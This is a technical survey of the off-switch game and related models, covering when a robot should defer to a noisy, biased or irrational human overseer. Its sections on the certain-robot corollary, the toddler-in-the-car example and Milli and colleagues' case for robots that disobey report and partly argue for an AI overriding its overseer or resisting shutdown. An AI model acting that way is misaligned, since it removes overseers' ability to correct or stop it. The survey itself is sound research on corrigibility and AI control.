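# Deference to noisy, biased or irrational human overseers in off-switch models

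## The off-switch game and its assumption of a rational human

The off-switch game is a one-round mathematical model with two players, a robot and a human who can turn it off. The robot can take an action it is considering, shut itself down, or announce the action and wait while the human either allows it or presses the switch. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) introduced the model in *The Off-Switch Game* to find out when a robot would have a reason of its own to leave the switch working. "Robot" here means any AI system, and the model is meant as a simplified version of situations with many people, many machines and long histories.

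The off-switch game addresses an old worry in AI safety. A machine with a fixed objective will usually achieve less of it once it is off, so it has a reason to prevent its shutdown even if nobody gave it a survival instinct. Stuart Russell, one of the model's four authors, puts it as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The game offers a solution, because a robot that works for the human's benefit, but is unsure what would benefit her, can gain by letting her decide whether to switch it off. But this argument relies on her pressing the switch for good reasons, and people also press switches by accident, in a panic or because they have misunderstood the situation.

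### Rules and payoffs

Write U for the value of the proposed action to the human. U can be positive or negative, and shutdown counts as zero. The human knows U but cannot write it down for the robot. The robot wants the outcome to be as good for her as possible and holds only a belief about U, that is, a probability for each value it might take. Both players receive the same payoff:

| Robot's move | Human would press the switch | Human would allow the action |
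|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | U |
| Act at once | U | U |
| Shut itself down | 0 | 0 |

The human's decision matters only in the top row. "Act at once" includes every way of bypassing her, including disabling the switch.

Let π(U) be the probability that the human allows an action worth U. The robot's incentive to defer is then

Δ = E[π(U)·U] − max(E[U], 0)

where E stands for the average over the robot's belief. The first term is what the robot expects from waiting. The second is what it expects from the better of its two alternatives, acting (worth E[U]) and shutting down (worth nothing). When Δ is positive the robot waits. A negative Δ does not always mean that the robot overrides the human: if the action looks bad on average, the robot simply turns itself off without asking.

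### Why a rational human is always worth waiting for

In this model, a rational human allows the action whenever U is zero or more and presses the switch whenever U is negative. Suppose a household robot proposes to throw out a pile of papers. The robot assigns a three-in-four chance that the pile is rubbish, in which case clearing it is worth 4 to the owner, and a one-in-four chance that she needs something in it, in which case the loss is 8. Acting at once is worth 3 − 2 = 1 on average. Waiting is worth 3, because she lets the robot clear the pile if it is rubbish and stops it otherwise. Δ is therefore 2, which equals the expected loss that her veto prevents.

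The general proof works the same way. Compared with acting at once, waiting for a rational human changes the outcome only when U is negative, replacing a loss with zero. Compared with shutting down, it changes the outcome only when U is positive, replacing zero with a gain. Waiting is therefore never worse than either alternative, and it is strictly better than both if the robot thinks U could have either sign. The human's choice is a hint about the sign of U, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues liken the result to a standard theorem about the value of information: a free and truthful hint cannot hurt a decision-maker who knows how to use it.

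The theorem holds however confident the robot is, but the incentive to defer shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. If the robot in the example puts the chance of important papers at one in a hundred, Δ drops from 2 to 0.08. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plot the same pattern for a bell-shaped belief, where Δ grows with the spread of the belief and shrinks as its average moves away from zero. A confident robot therefore gains very little by deferring to a rational human, and a little human error is enough to cancel that gain.

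If the human is replaced by a random event, such as lightning, that cuts the power with a fixed probability independent of U, the action goes ahead with the remaining probability p. Waiting is then worth p·E[U]. With p at one half, the paper-clearing robot expects 0.5 from waiting and 1 from acting. If E[U] is negative, waiting risks a loss that the robot could avoid by shutting down. So Δ is never above zero, and it equals zero only when E[U] is zero or when chance is certain to produce the outcome the robot would have chosen. The theorem therefore needs a link between the human's decision and U, which an off switch alone does not provide.

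The off-switch game also differs from earlier work on shutdown in how it models the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that the earlier work in effect treated a human pressing the switch like a lightning strike, an event that carries no information about whether the robot should be shut down, and that this is why it could at best make a robot indifferent to its switch.

### What else the theorem takes for granted

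Rationality is the assumption that matters most here, but the game makes others. Garber, Subramani and colleagues list several in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*: the robot and human share exactly the same payoff, there is a single round, the human knows everything the robot knows, and asking the human does not lower the payoff. They credit Freedman and Gleave with showing in 2022 that the main results need this last assumption. In the example above, the incentive of 0.08 disappears if interrupting the owner lowers her payoff by 0.1.

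Their own paper drops the assumption about knowledge, and the theorem fails even though the human is still perfectly rational. In their example, an assistant writes code to delete some files. The user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows which version the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely. The payoff is 3 for old code on the old system, 5 for new code on the new system, −5 for new code on the old system, which crashes the machine, and −1 for old code on the new system, which fails harmlessly. If the assistant always asks before running the code, the user does best to say yes only on version 2.0, and the average payoff is 1. If the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average is 1.75. Because the user cannot see the code, her veto is less precise than the original game assumes.

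Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a further limit of their game, which is that the switch is the robot's only source of information about U. A robot that could learn about U in another way might disable the switch, gather that information and only then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) adds the absence of other sources as a condition, alongside two already implicit in the theorem: that the robot's uncertainty is well calibrated and that the human's interventions are a sufficiently rational signal.

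Making the robot as unsure as possible is a poor way to secure deference. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot produces the most value when its uncertainty matches what the evidence warrants. Uncertainty beyond that point strengthens its incentive to wait but makes it less useful.

### A robot that is certain, and the toddler in the car

At the opposite extreme, the robot assigns all probability to a single value of U, so the averages drop out of the formula, leaving Δ = π(U)·U − max(U, 0).

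- If U is positive, the best alternative is to act, and Δ = π(U)·U − U = −U·(1 − π(U)). The robot loses U each time the human wrongly presses the switch.
- If U is negative, the best alternative is to shut down, and Δ = π(U)·U. This is again zero or below, since the robot suffers the loss each time she wrongly lets the action through.

(Readers who check this against the original should know that its equation 4 attaches these two expressions to the wrong signs of U. The slip survives in the conference version, *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), and leaves the conclusion unharmed.)

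In both cases Δ is zero if the human makes no mistakes at that value of U, and negative if there is any chance that she does. For example, if a robot knows its action is worth 4 and the human allows such actions 95 times in 100, waiting lowers its expected payoff by 0.2 and has no offsetting benefit, because the robot has nothing to learn from her. Waiting is therefore optimal for a robot that is certain of U only if the human is rational, and even then it only ties with the best alternative (the certain-robot corollary).

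Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do not treat this as a defect. They write that if the robot really does know what she wants and expects her to choose badly, it should take steps to prevent that. Their example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to offer the child a big red off switch. It is clear that the car should drive safely to school, but the toddler is a poor judge of whether it is doing so. They grant that something may be wrong with the driving, but a toddler could hardly work out what, or respond sensibly. They add that the point concerns reasoning capacity and would not apply to an adult with a physical disability.

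Almost everyone shares the intuition that a self-driving car should not let a toddler switch it off, and it is the best short argument for letting a machine override a person. But the case is easy because we know that the passenger is a toddler and assume that the car's confidence in its driving is justified. A robot in the off-switch game has only its own estimates of how competent the person is and how far to trust its own judgment. A car that mistook a worried adult for a toddler, or was wrongly sure of its driving, would make the same calculation and lock out someone who should have been able to stop it.

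### Ways of being wrong

Between the rational human and the lightning bolt there is a wide range of imperfect people, and the models describe them in different ways.

The most common description is the **Boltzmann-rational** or noisily rational human, whose mistakes become rarer as they become more costly. In the off-switch game she allows the action with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

where β measures how noisy she is. As β approaches 0 she becomes perfectly rational, and as β grows without limit she approaches a coin flip. With β at 4, the owner in the paper-clearing example wrongly blocks the harmless clear-out about 27 per cent of the time but wrongly permits the harmful one only about 12 per cent of the time. The robot's incentive to wait falls from 2 to a little under 1. The convention for β needs watching, because many papers turn it upside down. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving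 AI* (2026), for instance, uses β for the degree to which people maximise, so that a large value there means a more rational human. Here a large β always means more noise.

A **lapse** is a mistake whose probability does not depend on the stakes, such as a slip of the finger. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) defines a "p-rational" human who picks the better option with probability p, so her lapse rate is 1 − p. In the example, a lapse rate of 20 per cent lowers the robot's incentive to 1, close to the Boltzmann figure. Unlike the Boltzmann human, however, she is as likely to let the important papers go as to save the worthless ones.

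A **systematic bias** produces errors in the same direction each time. A nervous supervisor may press the switch too readily, and a complacent one may approve everything. Asking again does not help, because these errors do not average out as random ones do. Wängberg and colleagues allow for bias by giving the robot separate estimates of the human's reliability for good actions and for bad ones. The direction of the bias strongly affects the robot's incentive to defer. The paper-clearing robot still has an incentive of 0.5 if its owner blocks half of all harmless clear-outs but never lets important papers go, and it has none if the owner approves everything.

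### Obedience, corrigibility and three views of what to build

In the off-switch game, the robot decides whether to defer to the human before the human has said anything. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, study a robot that hears an order first and then chooses whether to follow it. They define the robot's **obedience** as the probability that it follows the order. Their example is again a car. It should give way when its owner takes over because it is going too fast in the snow, but it should not let a child switch on manual driving by accident.

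**Corrigibility** is a broader property, and its definition does not mention the overseer's judgement. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) defines a corrigible system as one that at least tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. Such a system does not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least report the damage, and it preserves the programmers' ability to correct it even as it modifies itself or builds new systems. Soares and colleagues doubted that uncertainty about the objective would produce such a system. A robot that is unsure what people want may still resist correction if the programmers made a mistake in the rule it uses to find out.

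These ideas lead to three different designs for a machine whose overseer makes mistakes.

One kind of machine overrides the human whenever it expects to serve her better by doing so, as a machine maximising U would. Milli and colleagues favour this in the long term, once machines have good enough models of people. Until then, they recommend a second kind, which makes the same kind of judgement but errs on the side of obedience because its model of her is likely to be wrong. A third kind accepts correction whatever it thinks of her competence, which is closest to what Soares and colleagues wanted.

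## How much human error it takes before a robot stops deferring

The three designs share the mathematics of the off-switch game, in which a robot that cares only about U stops deferring once the human's mistakes reduce U more than the mistakes it would make alone. They differ over what a machine should do about a fallible overseer.

To see why, compare every decision with the one a rational human would make. A robot that acts without asking falls short of that standard whenever U is negative, and a robot that shuts itself down falls short whenever U is positive. The human falls short when she blocks a good action or allows a bad one. In every case the mistake costs the size of U. The standard is the same for both players, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other:

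Δ = expected cost of the robot's own mistakes − expected cost of the human's mistakes

The robot's own mistakes here are those it would make if it chose the better of its two alternatives to deferring, acting and shutting down. The paper-clearing robot, for example, would throw out important papers one time in four and lose 8 each time. Its average loss from mistakes is therefore 2, and it should defer to any owner whose mistakes lead to a smaller average loss.

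This identity holds for every belief and every pattern of human error. Calculating a number from it, such as the share of decisions the human can get wrong before the robot stops deferring, requires assumptions about both the belief and the error pattern.

### The formula for a bell-shaped belief

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean μ and variance σ². The mean is the robot's best estimate of what the action is worth, and σ measures how unsure it is. They prove that

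Δ = σ²·E[π′(U)] − |μ|·Pr(C)

Here π′ is the slope of π, the rate at which the human's probability of allowing the action rises with the action's value. C stands for a correction, in which she does the opposite of what the robot would have done alone. She corrects it by pressing the switch if μ is positive, because the robot would have acted, and by allowing the action if μ is negative, because the robot would have shut down.

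The proof rests on Stein's lemma, a standard result about normal distributions. For any reasonably smooth function f,

E[U·f(U)] = μ·E[f(U)] + σ²·E[f′(U)]

Replacing f with π shows that the value of waiting, E[π(U)·U], equals μ·E[π] + σ²·E[π′]. The last step is to subtract the value of the best alternative.

- If μ is positive, the alternative is to act, which is worth μ. The result is σ²·E[π′] − μ·(1 − E[π]), and 1 − E[π] is the probability that she presses the switch.
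- If μ is negative, the alternative is to shut down, which is worth nothing. The result is σ²·E[π′] − |μ|·E[π], and E[π] is the probability that she lets the action through.

Both lines match the formula. (The proof sketch in the paper attaches the two cases to the wrong signs of μ, but the formula it arrives at is correct.)

The second term, |μ|·Pr(C), is what the robot would expect to lose if corrections were independent of U, because it would then lose |μ| per correction on average. The first term is what the robot gains by letting the human correct it. It equals the covariance between her decision and U, which measures how closely the two move together. The covariance is zero if her decision is independent of U. If she tends to block the better actions, the covariance is negative, and waiting for her is worse than being corrected at random.

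For a Boltzmann-rational human, the average slope is E[π·(1 − π)] divided by β. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the numerator measures how unpredictable she is. The robot has little reason to ask a supervisor who nearly always presses the switch, because it knows the answer in advance. The denominator lowers the slope for a very noisy human, who is also unpredictable but whose answers have little to do with U.

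The plots show Δ for such a human as σ and β vary, with one panel each for negative, zero and positive μ. In every panel, the robot's incentive to defer is weakest when the robot is sure and the human is noisy, as with the toddler in the self-driving car, and strongest when the robot is unsure and the human is reliable. A black line marks where Δ reaches zero. The panel for μ = 0 has no such line because the robot has no preference of its own between acting and switching off, so it gains by deferring to any human who does better than chance.

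The robot stops deferring when the human's noise, β, exceeds σ²/(2|μ|), where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the robot's normal belief about the action's value. To see why, suppose the robot learned that the action was worth either +u or −u, but not which. The odds that its own guess about the sign is right would be exp(2|μ|u/σ²), and the odds that a Boltzmann human chooses correctly would be exp(u/β). These odds are equal when β = σ²/(2|μ|), whatever the value of u. So at every level of stakes, the human is more reliable than the robot's guess if β is below this threshold and less reliable if it is above.

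If the robot's σ doubles, it can tolerate four times as much noise, and if its estimate μ doubles, it can tolerate half as much. How much noise is too much therefore depends on both σ and μ. A robot that wrongly halves its σ will start overriding people when their noise reaches a quarter of the level it should tolerate.

### A worked example

This example's figures come from the formulas above, not from the published papers. Suppose μ and σ are both 1. The robot then expects the action to be worth 1, with a 15.9 per cent chance that it does harm. When it does, the average harm is only about 0.53, because large harms are much less likely than small ones. A robot that acts without asking therefore loses 0.083 on average through its own mistakes.

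If the human is rational, Δ equals that figure, as it should. Her probability of allowing the action jumps from 0 to 1 at U = 0, so the average slope is the height of the bell curve there, 0.242. She corrects the robot with probability 0.159, so Δ = 0.242 − 0.159 = 0.083.

Now let her lapse with probability e, whatever is at stake. Her mistakes fall on good and bad actions alike, so each costs the average size of U regardless of sign, which is 1.167. The incentive becomes

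Δ = 0.083 − 1.167e

and it reaches zero when e is 7.1 per cent. A person who gets 92 decisions in 100 right is already not worth waiting for.

Suppose instead that she never slips but sees U imperfectly. She perceives U plus a random error with standard deviation t, and allows the action if the result looks positive. Writing s for √(1 + t²), φ for the height of the standard bell curve and Φ for the area under it to the left of a point, the formula gives

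Δ = φ(1/s)/s − Φ(−1/s)

At t = 0.5, the robot's gain from deferring is still 0.054. It reaches zero near t = 0.88, where the human makes the wrong choice in 16.3 per cent of cases, more than twice the error rate at which lapses end deference. The Boltzmann model gives almost the same error rate. Its threshold is β = 0.5, where she errs 15.9 per cent of the time, exactly as often as the robot would if it acted alone.

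| Kind of human error | Deference ends at | Her error rate there | Average cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lapses | e = 0.071 | 7.1% | 1.17 |
| Noisy perception | t = 0.88 | 16.3% | 0.51 |
| Boltzmann noise | β = 0.5 | 15.9% | 0.53 |

In each row, the error rate multiplied by the average loss per error comes to 0.083, the loss from the robot's own mistakes. The rates differ because a human with noisy perception errs mostly when U is close to zero and the choice hardly matters, while a human who lapses is as likely to block an action worth 3 as one worth 0.1.

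Error rates alone are a poor guide to who should decide. A human with a lapse rate of 10 per cent is right more often than the robot, which would be wrong 15.9 per cent of the time if it acted alone. The robot still does better by overriding her, because its errors lose about half as much utility as hers on average. Assessing whether a real overseer is good enough therefore requires knowing how much utility her errors lose as well as how often she makes them.

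The lapse threshold also collapses as the robot becomes more confident. What matters is the ratio of its estimate to its uncertainty:

| μ/σ | Chance that the robot is wrong if it acts alone | Lapse rate at which it stops deferring |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30.9% | 22% |
| 1 | 15.9% | 7.1% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.42% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 0.013% |

The middle column is also the error rate at which the robot stops deferring to a Boltzmann human. In the last row, that rate is one error in 8,000 decisions, so a human who makes one error in 1,000 errs eight times too often for the robot to defer.

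### Beliefs and errors of other shapes

A bell curve is a poor description of many real beliefs, which are often lopsided. For example, an action may be slightly useful nearly every time and disastrous once in a while. Wängberg and colleagues object that in many cases neither a normally distributed belief nor a Boltzmann model of the human is a natural assumption, and they rework the game so that the robot can hold any belief.

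"A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game" treats the imperfect human as a rational player who sometimes has the wrong goal. A human who chooses correctly with probability p behaves exactly like one who pursues her true utility function, U, with probability p and the opposite of U otherwise. This equivalence makes it possible to apply the Harsanyi transformation, a standard device in game theory that turns a player's ignorance about the game into a random move by "Nature". Nature first decides whether the robot's proposed action is good or bad for the human, and then whether she pursues U or its opposite. Of the four possible games that result, the human and robot want the same thing in two and have directly opposed interests in the other two. The robot has to move without knowing which game it is in.

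To choose well, the robot then needs only five numbers:

- p₊, the probability that U is zero or more (the probability that it is negative, p₋, is 1 − p₊);
- G, the average gain when U is zero or more;
- L, the average loss when U is negative, written as a positive number;
- r₊, the probability that the human allows a good action;
- r₋, the probability that she blocks a bad one.

Acting at once is worth p₊·G − p₋·L. Waiting is worth p₊·r₊·G − p₋·(1 − r₋)·L, since the robot collects the gains she allows and suffers the losses she fails to stop. Subtracting the second from the first shows that acting is better than waiting when

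p₊·(1 − r₊)·G > p₋·r₋·L

The left side is the gain lost when the human wrongly shuts the robot down, and the right side is the loss avoided when she rightly does so. If acting is better than shutting down, the robot overrides her when the left side is larger. Otherwise, it compares waiting for her decision with shutting down, and waits when the gains from the good actions she would allow exceed the losses from the bad ones she would fail to stop.

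The paper's Corollary 10 gives a different rule, which cannot be right. In the same notation, it says the robot should act when −p₊·r₊·G − p₋·r₋·L is above zero. Neither term can be positive, so the robot would never prefer acting to waiting, even with the toddler in charge of the switch. The statement of the preceding theorem has a related error. It uses the probability that the human blocks a bad action instead of the probability that she allows one. The theorem's proof uses the correct term, and the correct inequality above follows from it.

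Under the corrected rule, two robots with the same average estimate of U can tolerate very different amounts of human error. The paper-clearing robot and the robot with μ = σ = 1 both expect 1 from acting. For the paper-clearing robot, p₊·G is 3 and p₋·L is 2. If its owner catches every important pile, she can also block up to two-thirds of the harmless clear-outs before the robot would do better to ignore her. For the other robot, the two figures are 1.083 and 0.083, and a human who catches every harmful action can block only 7.7 per cent of the good ones. If the human blocks good actions and allows harmful ones at the same rate, the limits are 40 per cent and 7 per cent. The paper-clearing robot tolerates so much more error because its own mistakes, though rare, are large.

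The five numbers are less general than Wängberg and colleagues suggest. Multiplying an average gain by an average rate of permission is valid only if the human is no more likely to allow a very good action than a barely good one, and likewise for bad actions. Lapses meet that condition, but noisy perception doesn't. A robot that tracked only how often its overseer was right about good and bad actions would therefore underrate anyone whose mistakes are mostly small. At t = 0.5 in the worked example, the human blocks about 7.3 per cent of good actions and 78 per cent of bad ones. Using the rule, the robot would estimate that her vetoes lose 0.079 on good actions and save 0.065 on bad ones, so it would override her. The true incentive to defer is 0.054, nearly two-thirds of what a rational human's veto would be worth.

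A human who applies a shifted cut-off, pressing whenever U falls below 1 for example, needs separate treatment.

### A robot that learns what the human wants

So far the robot's belief about U has been given. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) let the robot form that belief from evidence. A signalling game has a sender who knows something and a receiver who must act on the sender's message. Here the human is the sender, and her message is a list of her choices between pairs of options. In their running example, a risotto, the robot sees which of two amounts of butter she prefers in eight or thirty comparisons, and estimates how much she would like every other amount. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical method that produces a range of plausible taste curves instead of a single best one. The robot can then cook a new recipe in place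 of her best known one, leave things as they are, or ask her.

The human in this game has noisy perception, as in the worked example. She perceives the value of each recipe with a random error, so she chooses almost at random between dishes she likes about equally but almost never mistakes a terrible dish for a good one. The robot learned her tastes from choices affected by the same noise.

Benavoli and colleagues prove a result with four cases:

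| | Robot certain of her values | Robot uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Rational human | Asking ties with the best alternative | Asking is always optimal |
| Noisy human | Asking is never optimal | It depends on the amounts of noise and uncertainty |

The first three cases agree with the 2016 paper, and a threshold like t = 0.88 applies in the fourth. This analysis improves on the 2016 paper by deriving the robot's uncertainty from an actual learning procedure. In another version of the model, the human's errors involve no chance. She cannot tell two options apart when their values lie within a fixed distance of each other. Here too, the robot will stay under an imperfect human's supervision only if it is uncertain.

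In their set-up, a robot that is certain of its estimate is also correct, because both players start from the same true account of how the human's tastes might vary. But they note that the proof requires only that the robot treat its estimate as exact. For such a robot, the human's veto adds nothing but the chance of a mistake, even when the estimate is wrong.

Benavoli and colleagues show this in simulations. They drew 1,000 sets of tastes at random, generated 30 noisy preferences from each and had the robot infer the tastes by four methods. Three methods track uncertainty, with varying accuracy. The fourth keeps only the most probable set of tastes, which they treat as equivalent to training an ordinary neural network. The robot using the fourth method never deferred in any of the 1,000 runs, even though 30 noisy preferences cannot determine someone's tastes exactly. The other three methods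 led to broadly similar decisions.

The theorem guarantees the zero. Rough approximations of the uncertainty did nearly as well as the most accurate one, which is a more useful finding because it means a robot may not need much computation to have a reason to defer. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that designers should not estimate human values with models that give no measure of uncertainty. This warning is sound for robots that maximise expected value, but it concerns how a robot uses its estimate more than the type of model. It would not apply to a neural network that supplied a range of estimates, or to a machine built to accept shutdown for some other reason.

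Benavoli and colleagues also add a penalty for communication, which grows with the length of the human's message and includes one more unit if the robot asks her to decide. A robot that is certain what the human wants then won't defer even if she is rational, because it gains nothing by asking and incurs the penalty. An uncertain robot will still defer, but it tolerates less human error. In the worked example with lapses, a penalty of 0.04 for asking lowers the highest acceptable lapse rate from 7.1 to about 3.7 per cent. The researchers advise anyone who values the off switch not to penalise the robot for using it to ask. A company that trains an assistant to interrupt its users less can add this penalty by accident.

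In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) argue that inconsistent choices are not always errors. Developers commonly train language models on judgements from people who must pick the better of two answers. Someone who values both honesty and kindness, for example, may find one answer more honest and the other kinder, with no fixed rate of exchange between the two values. If she has to choose anyway, she may choose differently on different days. A system that assumes a single scale of value will treat those reversals as noise and so, by the threshold above, will have less reason to defer to her, although she has made no mistake. The paper proposes letting people answer that neither option is better and having the machine learn several scales of value at once.

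The same paper points out that the robot decides what to propose as well as whether to ask. It can propose whatever it expects to be best for her, whatever she is most likely to approve, or whatever has the highest expected value after accounting for her noisy verdict. The paper calls the second strategy "corporate" because it generates many messages over many rounds, which is profitable for a company that charges by use. Under the third, the robot favours improvements large or clear enough for her to recognise. Her error rate therefore depends partly on what the robot proposes, and a person who judges close calls badly may do well with proposals whose merits are easy to see.

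### The price of a more uncertain robot

Making a robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants strengthens its incentive to defer but makes it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show this in simulations of a designer who programs a robot for a customer she has never met. She knows from market research how much customers vary, and she knows that each customer will give the robot a noisy indication of what they want. The designer can raise Δ by programming the robot to treat that indication as less reliable than it is, which leaves the robot more uncertain about the customer's preferences than it would be if it weighed the indication correctly.

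In the worked example, the human is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, twice the noise at which a robot with μ = σ = 1 stops deferring. A robot with accurate beliefs acts without her and earns 1 on average. For it to wait, the designer has to make it believe σ is above √2, or about 1.41. But the true spread of U is still 1, so waiting for this human is worth only about 0.87. Letting her decide therefore loses roughly an eighth of the action's average value.

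Hadfield-Menell and colleagues repeated the simulation with more actions for the robot to choose from, and found that each increase meant sacrificing more value to give the robot the same incentive to wait. In their explanation, a robot that knows too little about the customer cannot pick a good action to propose. She can use the off switch to veto a bad proposal, but not to point to the better action that the robot passed over. They infer that incentives for oversight become harder to create as an AI system's decisions become more complex.

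All of these losses are calculated as if the designer knew how uncertain the robot should be. The simulations draw customers from the same distribution she assumes, so an accurately calibrated robot is bound to do best. If real customers varied more than she expected from her market research, a robot calibrated to that research would be overconfident, and some of the uncertainty that looks excessive in the simulations would correct for that.

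## The case for a robot that sometimes disobeys

In the off-switch game, a robot stops deferring when the human's choices are too noisy, given what it already believes about the action. It sees only one decision, so it has little chance to improve that belief. A robot that works for someone over weeks hears many instructions, and each is evidence of what she wants, even if some are mistakes. Milli and colleagues argue that such a robot can learn from this evidence to recognise the orders she would not have given had she chosen well, and that it serves her better by disobeying them.

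### The supervision model

Their model is a "supervision POMDP". The letters stand for partially observable Markov decision process, a standard description of an agent that has to act without seeing everything that matters. In each round the human orders an action, and the robot then takes either that action or another of its own choosing. Both receive the same reward, which is a weighted sum of the action's features:

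reward = θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + …

The features φ are properties such as the length and price of a journey, and the reward parameters θ measure how much the human cares about each. Both players can see the features, but only the human knows θ. She is noisily rational, as in the off-switch game, but she now chooses among several actions. She orders each action with probability proportional to exp(value/β).

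A blindly obedient robot carries out every order. The alternative is a robot that uses inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that infer someone's preferences from their choices. It estimates θ from all the orders so far, including the latest, and takes the action that is best according to that estimate.

In the full model, the robot's actions can change the situations it faces later. Milli and colleagues simplify this to a repeated game in which each round's situation is independent of earlier actions. The robot then has no reason to give up reward now to learn something useful for later, so its best policy is to take the action that looks best in the current round. The human's orders also depend only on the situation and on θ. However often the robot ignores her, the quality of her orders stays the same, and she never loses patience, exaggerates or switches it off. Disobedience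 therefore has fewer drawbacks in this model than it would with a real person.

Milli and colleagues set the robot's obedience, its probability of following an order, against its autonomy advantage. The autonomy advantage, written A here because Δ already stands for the incentive to defer, is the extra reward the robot expects to earn by choosing for itself:

A = E[reward of the robot's action − reward of the ordered action]

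### Why the robot gains by disobeying

A robot that always follows the human's orders gets exactly the reward that those orders produce, so its autonomy advantage is zero. A robot can do better than the orders only by disobeying some of them.

The optimal robot's advantage is not negative in any round. Because the reward is a weighted sum, the expected reward of an action depends only on the average value of each θ, given everything the robot has heard. The optimal robot calculates these averages and takes the action with the highest expected reward. The ordered action is always among the candidates, so the robot rejects it only if it expects another to do better. The value-of-information argument for deference in the off-switch game applies here too, but the robot sometimes makes the best use of a noisy order by disobeying it.

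"Never negative" refers to an average over all the people the robot might be serving, weighted by its initial beliefs. Someone with unusual tastes may be worse off with this robot than with an obedient one until this robot has heard enough of her orders.

If the human is rational, the optimal robot is blindly obedient. Every θ that fits her orders so far makes her latest order the best action available, so that order is also best for the average of those θs. Milli and colleagues also prove the converse, that the optimal robot is blindly obedient only if she is rational. If she makes mistakes, the robot's estimate still approaches her true θ, and the robot eventually identifies orders that do not fit it. The converse assumes that her orders carry some information. The robot learns nothing from a human who gives orders completely at random, and if it also had no initial preference among the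 actions, obeying her would be as good as anything else.

After seeing enough orders, the robot follows an order only when it is optimal. Its obedience falls to the share of the human's orders that are optimal, and its advantage over an obedient robot rises to the full amount that her mistakes would have lost. A worse decision-maker therefore eventually gains more from a disobedient robot. These results hold for any method of estimating θ that converges on the truth, so designers can use methods that need less computation than the ideal one.

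The supervision model and the off-switch game agree about a single order to stop. If a robot would otherwise act, it has a positive incentive to defer exactly when the actions the human would stop are harmful on average, and in that case it should obey once she has said "stop". The supervision model adds the history of earlier orders. Each earlier order makes the robot more certain of what the human wants, so it should tolerate less noise in her orders.

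### An order that does not fit

A robot can use a series of individually unreliable orders to infer that the latest is probably a slip. In a made-up example, a self-driving car carries the same passenger on several trips, and on each she orders it to take either a toll road or a slower free one. The car is given the tolls and journey times but not whether she values a minute at £1 or 20p, and it initially assigns the two values equal probability. The noise parameter for her orders, β, is 2.

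| Trip | Time saved by toll road | Toll | Net value at £1 a minute | Net value at 20p a minute | Her order | Car's belief in 20p after the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 minutes | £6 | +£4 | −£4 | Free road | 88% |
| 2 | 5 minutes | £3 | +£2 | −£2 | Free road | 95% |
| 3 | 5 minutes | £3 | +£2 | −£2 | Free road | 98% |
| 4 | 10 minutes | £6 | +£4 | −£4 | Toll road | 88% |

With £4 at stake she gives the right order 88 per cent of the time, so her order on the first trip multiplies the odds in favour of 20p by about 7.4. With £2 at stake she is right only 73 per cent of the time, so an order changes the odds by a factor of about 2.7. The order on the fourth trip divides the odds by about 7.4, which is not enough to outweigh the other three. The car's average estimate for a minute is now about 30p, so the ten minutes are worth roughly £3 to her and the toll is £6. Obeying would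 lose her about £3 on average, so the car takes the free road.

If the same order had come on the first trip, the car would have put the chance of £1 a minute at 88 per cent and obeyed, expecting a gain of about £3. The car's decision therefore depends on the history as well as the order.

The car is still wrong in 12 per cent of cases with this history, when she really does value a minute at £1 and ignoring her loses her £4. If she orders the toll road again on an identical fifth trip, the odds that she values a minute at £1 become even, and after a sixth order the car complies. But in the model she cannot insist during the fourth trip itself, although most passengers would, and a firm "yes, I mean it" would be much better evidence than one more independent order.

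If the car eventually becomes certain that she values a minute at 20p, it will disregard her orders to take the toll road on trips like the first. Those are 12 per cent of her orders on such trips, and disregarding them leaves her better off by an average of 48p per trip than she would be with an obedient car.

### Simulated humans

Milli and colleagues simulated the repeated game with 10 actions, 10 features and β = 2. They drew each human's θ and each action's features from standard normal distributions. The robot estimated θ by maximum likelihood, choosing the value that made the orders so far most probable. Over 100 rounds, its advantage rose towards the theoretical maximum, while its obedience declined towards the probability that an order was optimal.

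They then varied the noise, setting β to 1, 2, 5 and 10, and measured the advantage after 0, 10, 100 and 500 rounds. The robot eventually gained a larger advantage with noisier humans, but it took longer to do so, and at first it could gain less from a noisy human than from a reliable one. This is because a human's mistakes give the robot something to correct but also make her preferences harder to learn.

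The paper does not report the maximum possible gain, but it can be calculated from the settings. The best of the ten actions is worth about 4.7 on average, and a random action is worth zero. At β = 10 the human's orders are worth about 0.9, so the robot could gain up to 3.9. With more noise the maximum gain approaches 4.7, but the number of orders the robot needs to understand the human grows without limit. The people who would benefit most from a robot that overrides them are therefore the ones it takes longest to understand, and a robot that overrode them early would be relying mainly on its initial beliefs.

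In these simulations, the robot knows which features matter and the general form of the human's errors. The simulations confirm that the effects the theorems predict appear quickly enough to be practical in that setting, but they provide no evidence about real people.

### Assistants that act on inferred intent

Software that acts on what a user probably meant is much older than the supervision model. Milli and colleagues cite the "Do What I Mean" packages that Warren Teitelman described in 1970, which corrected programming errors by interpreting what the programmer had intended. They also cite 2003 work by Carl Gutwin and colleagues on shared screens. Network delays made a remote user's cursor jitter, so the program displayed a prediction of her intended path instead of the one it had received. In assistive teleoperation, a person steers a robot arm with a crude or shaky input, and the robot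 combines that input with its own prediction of where she wants the arm to go.

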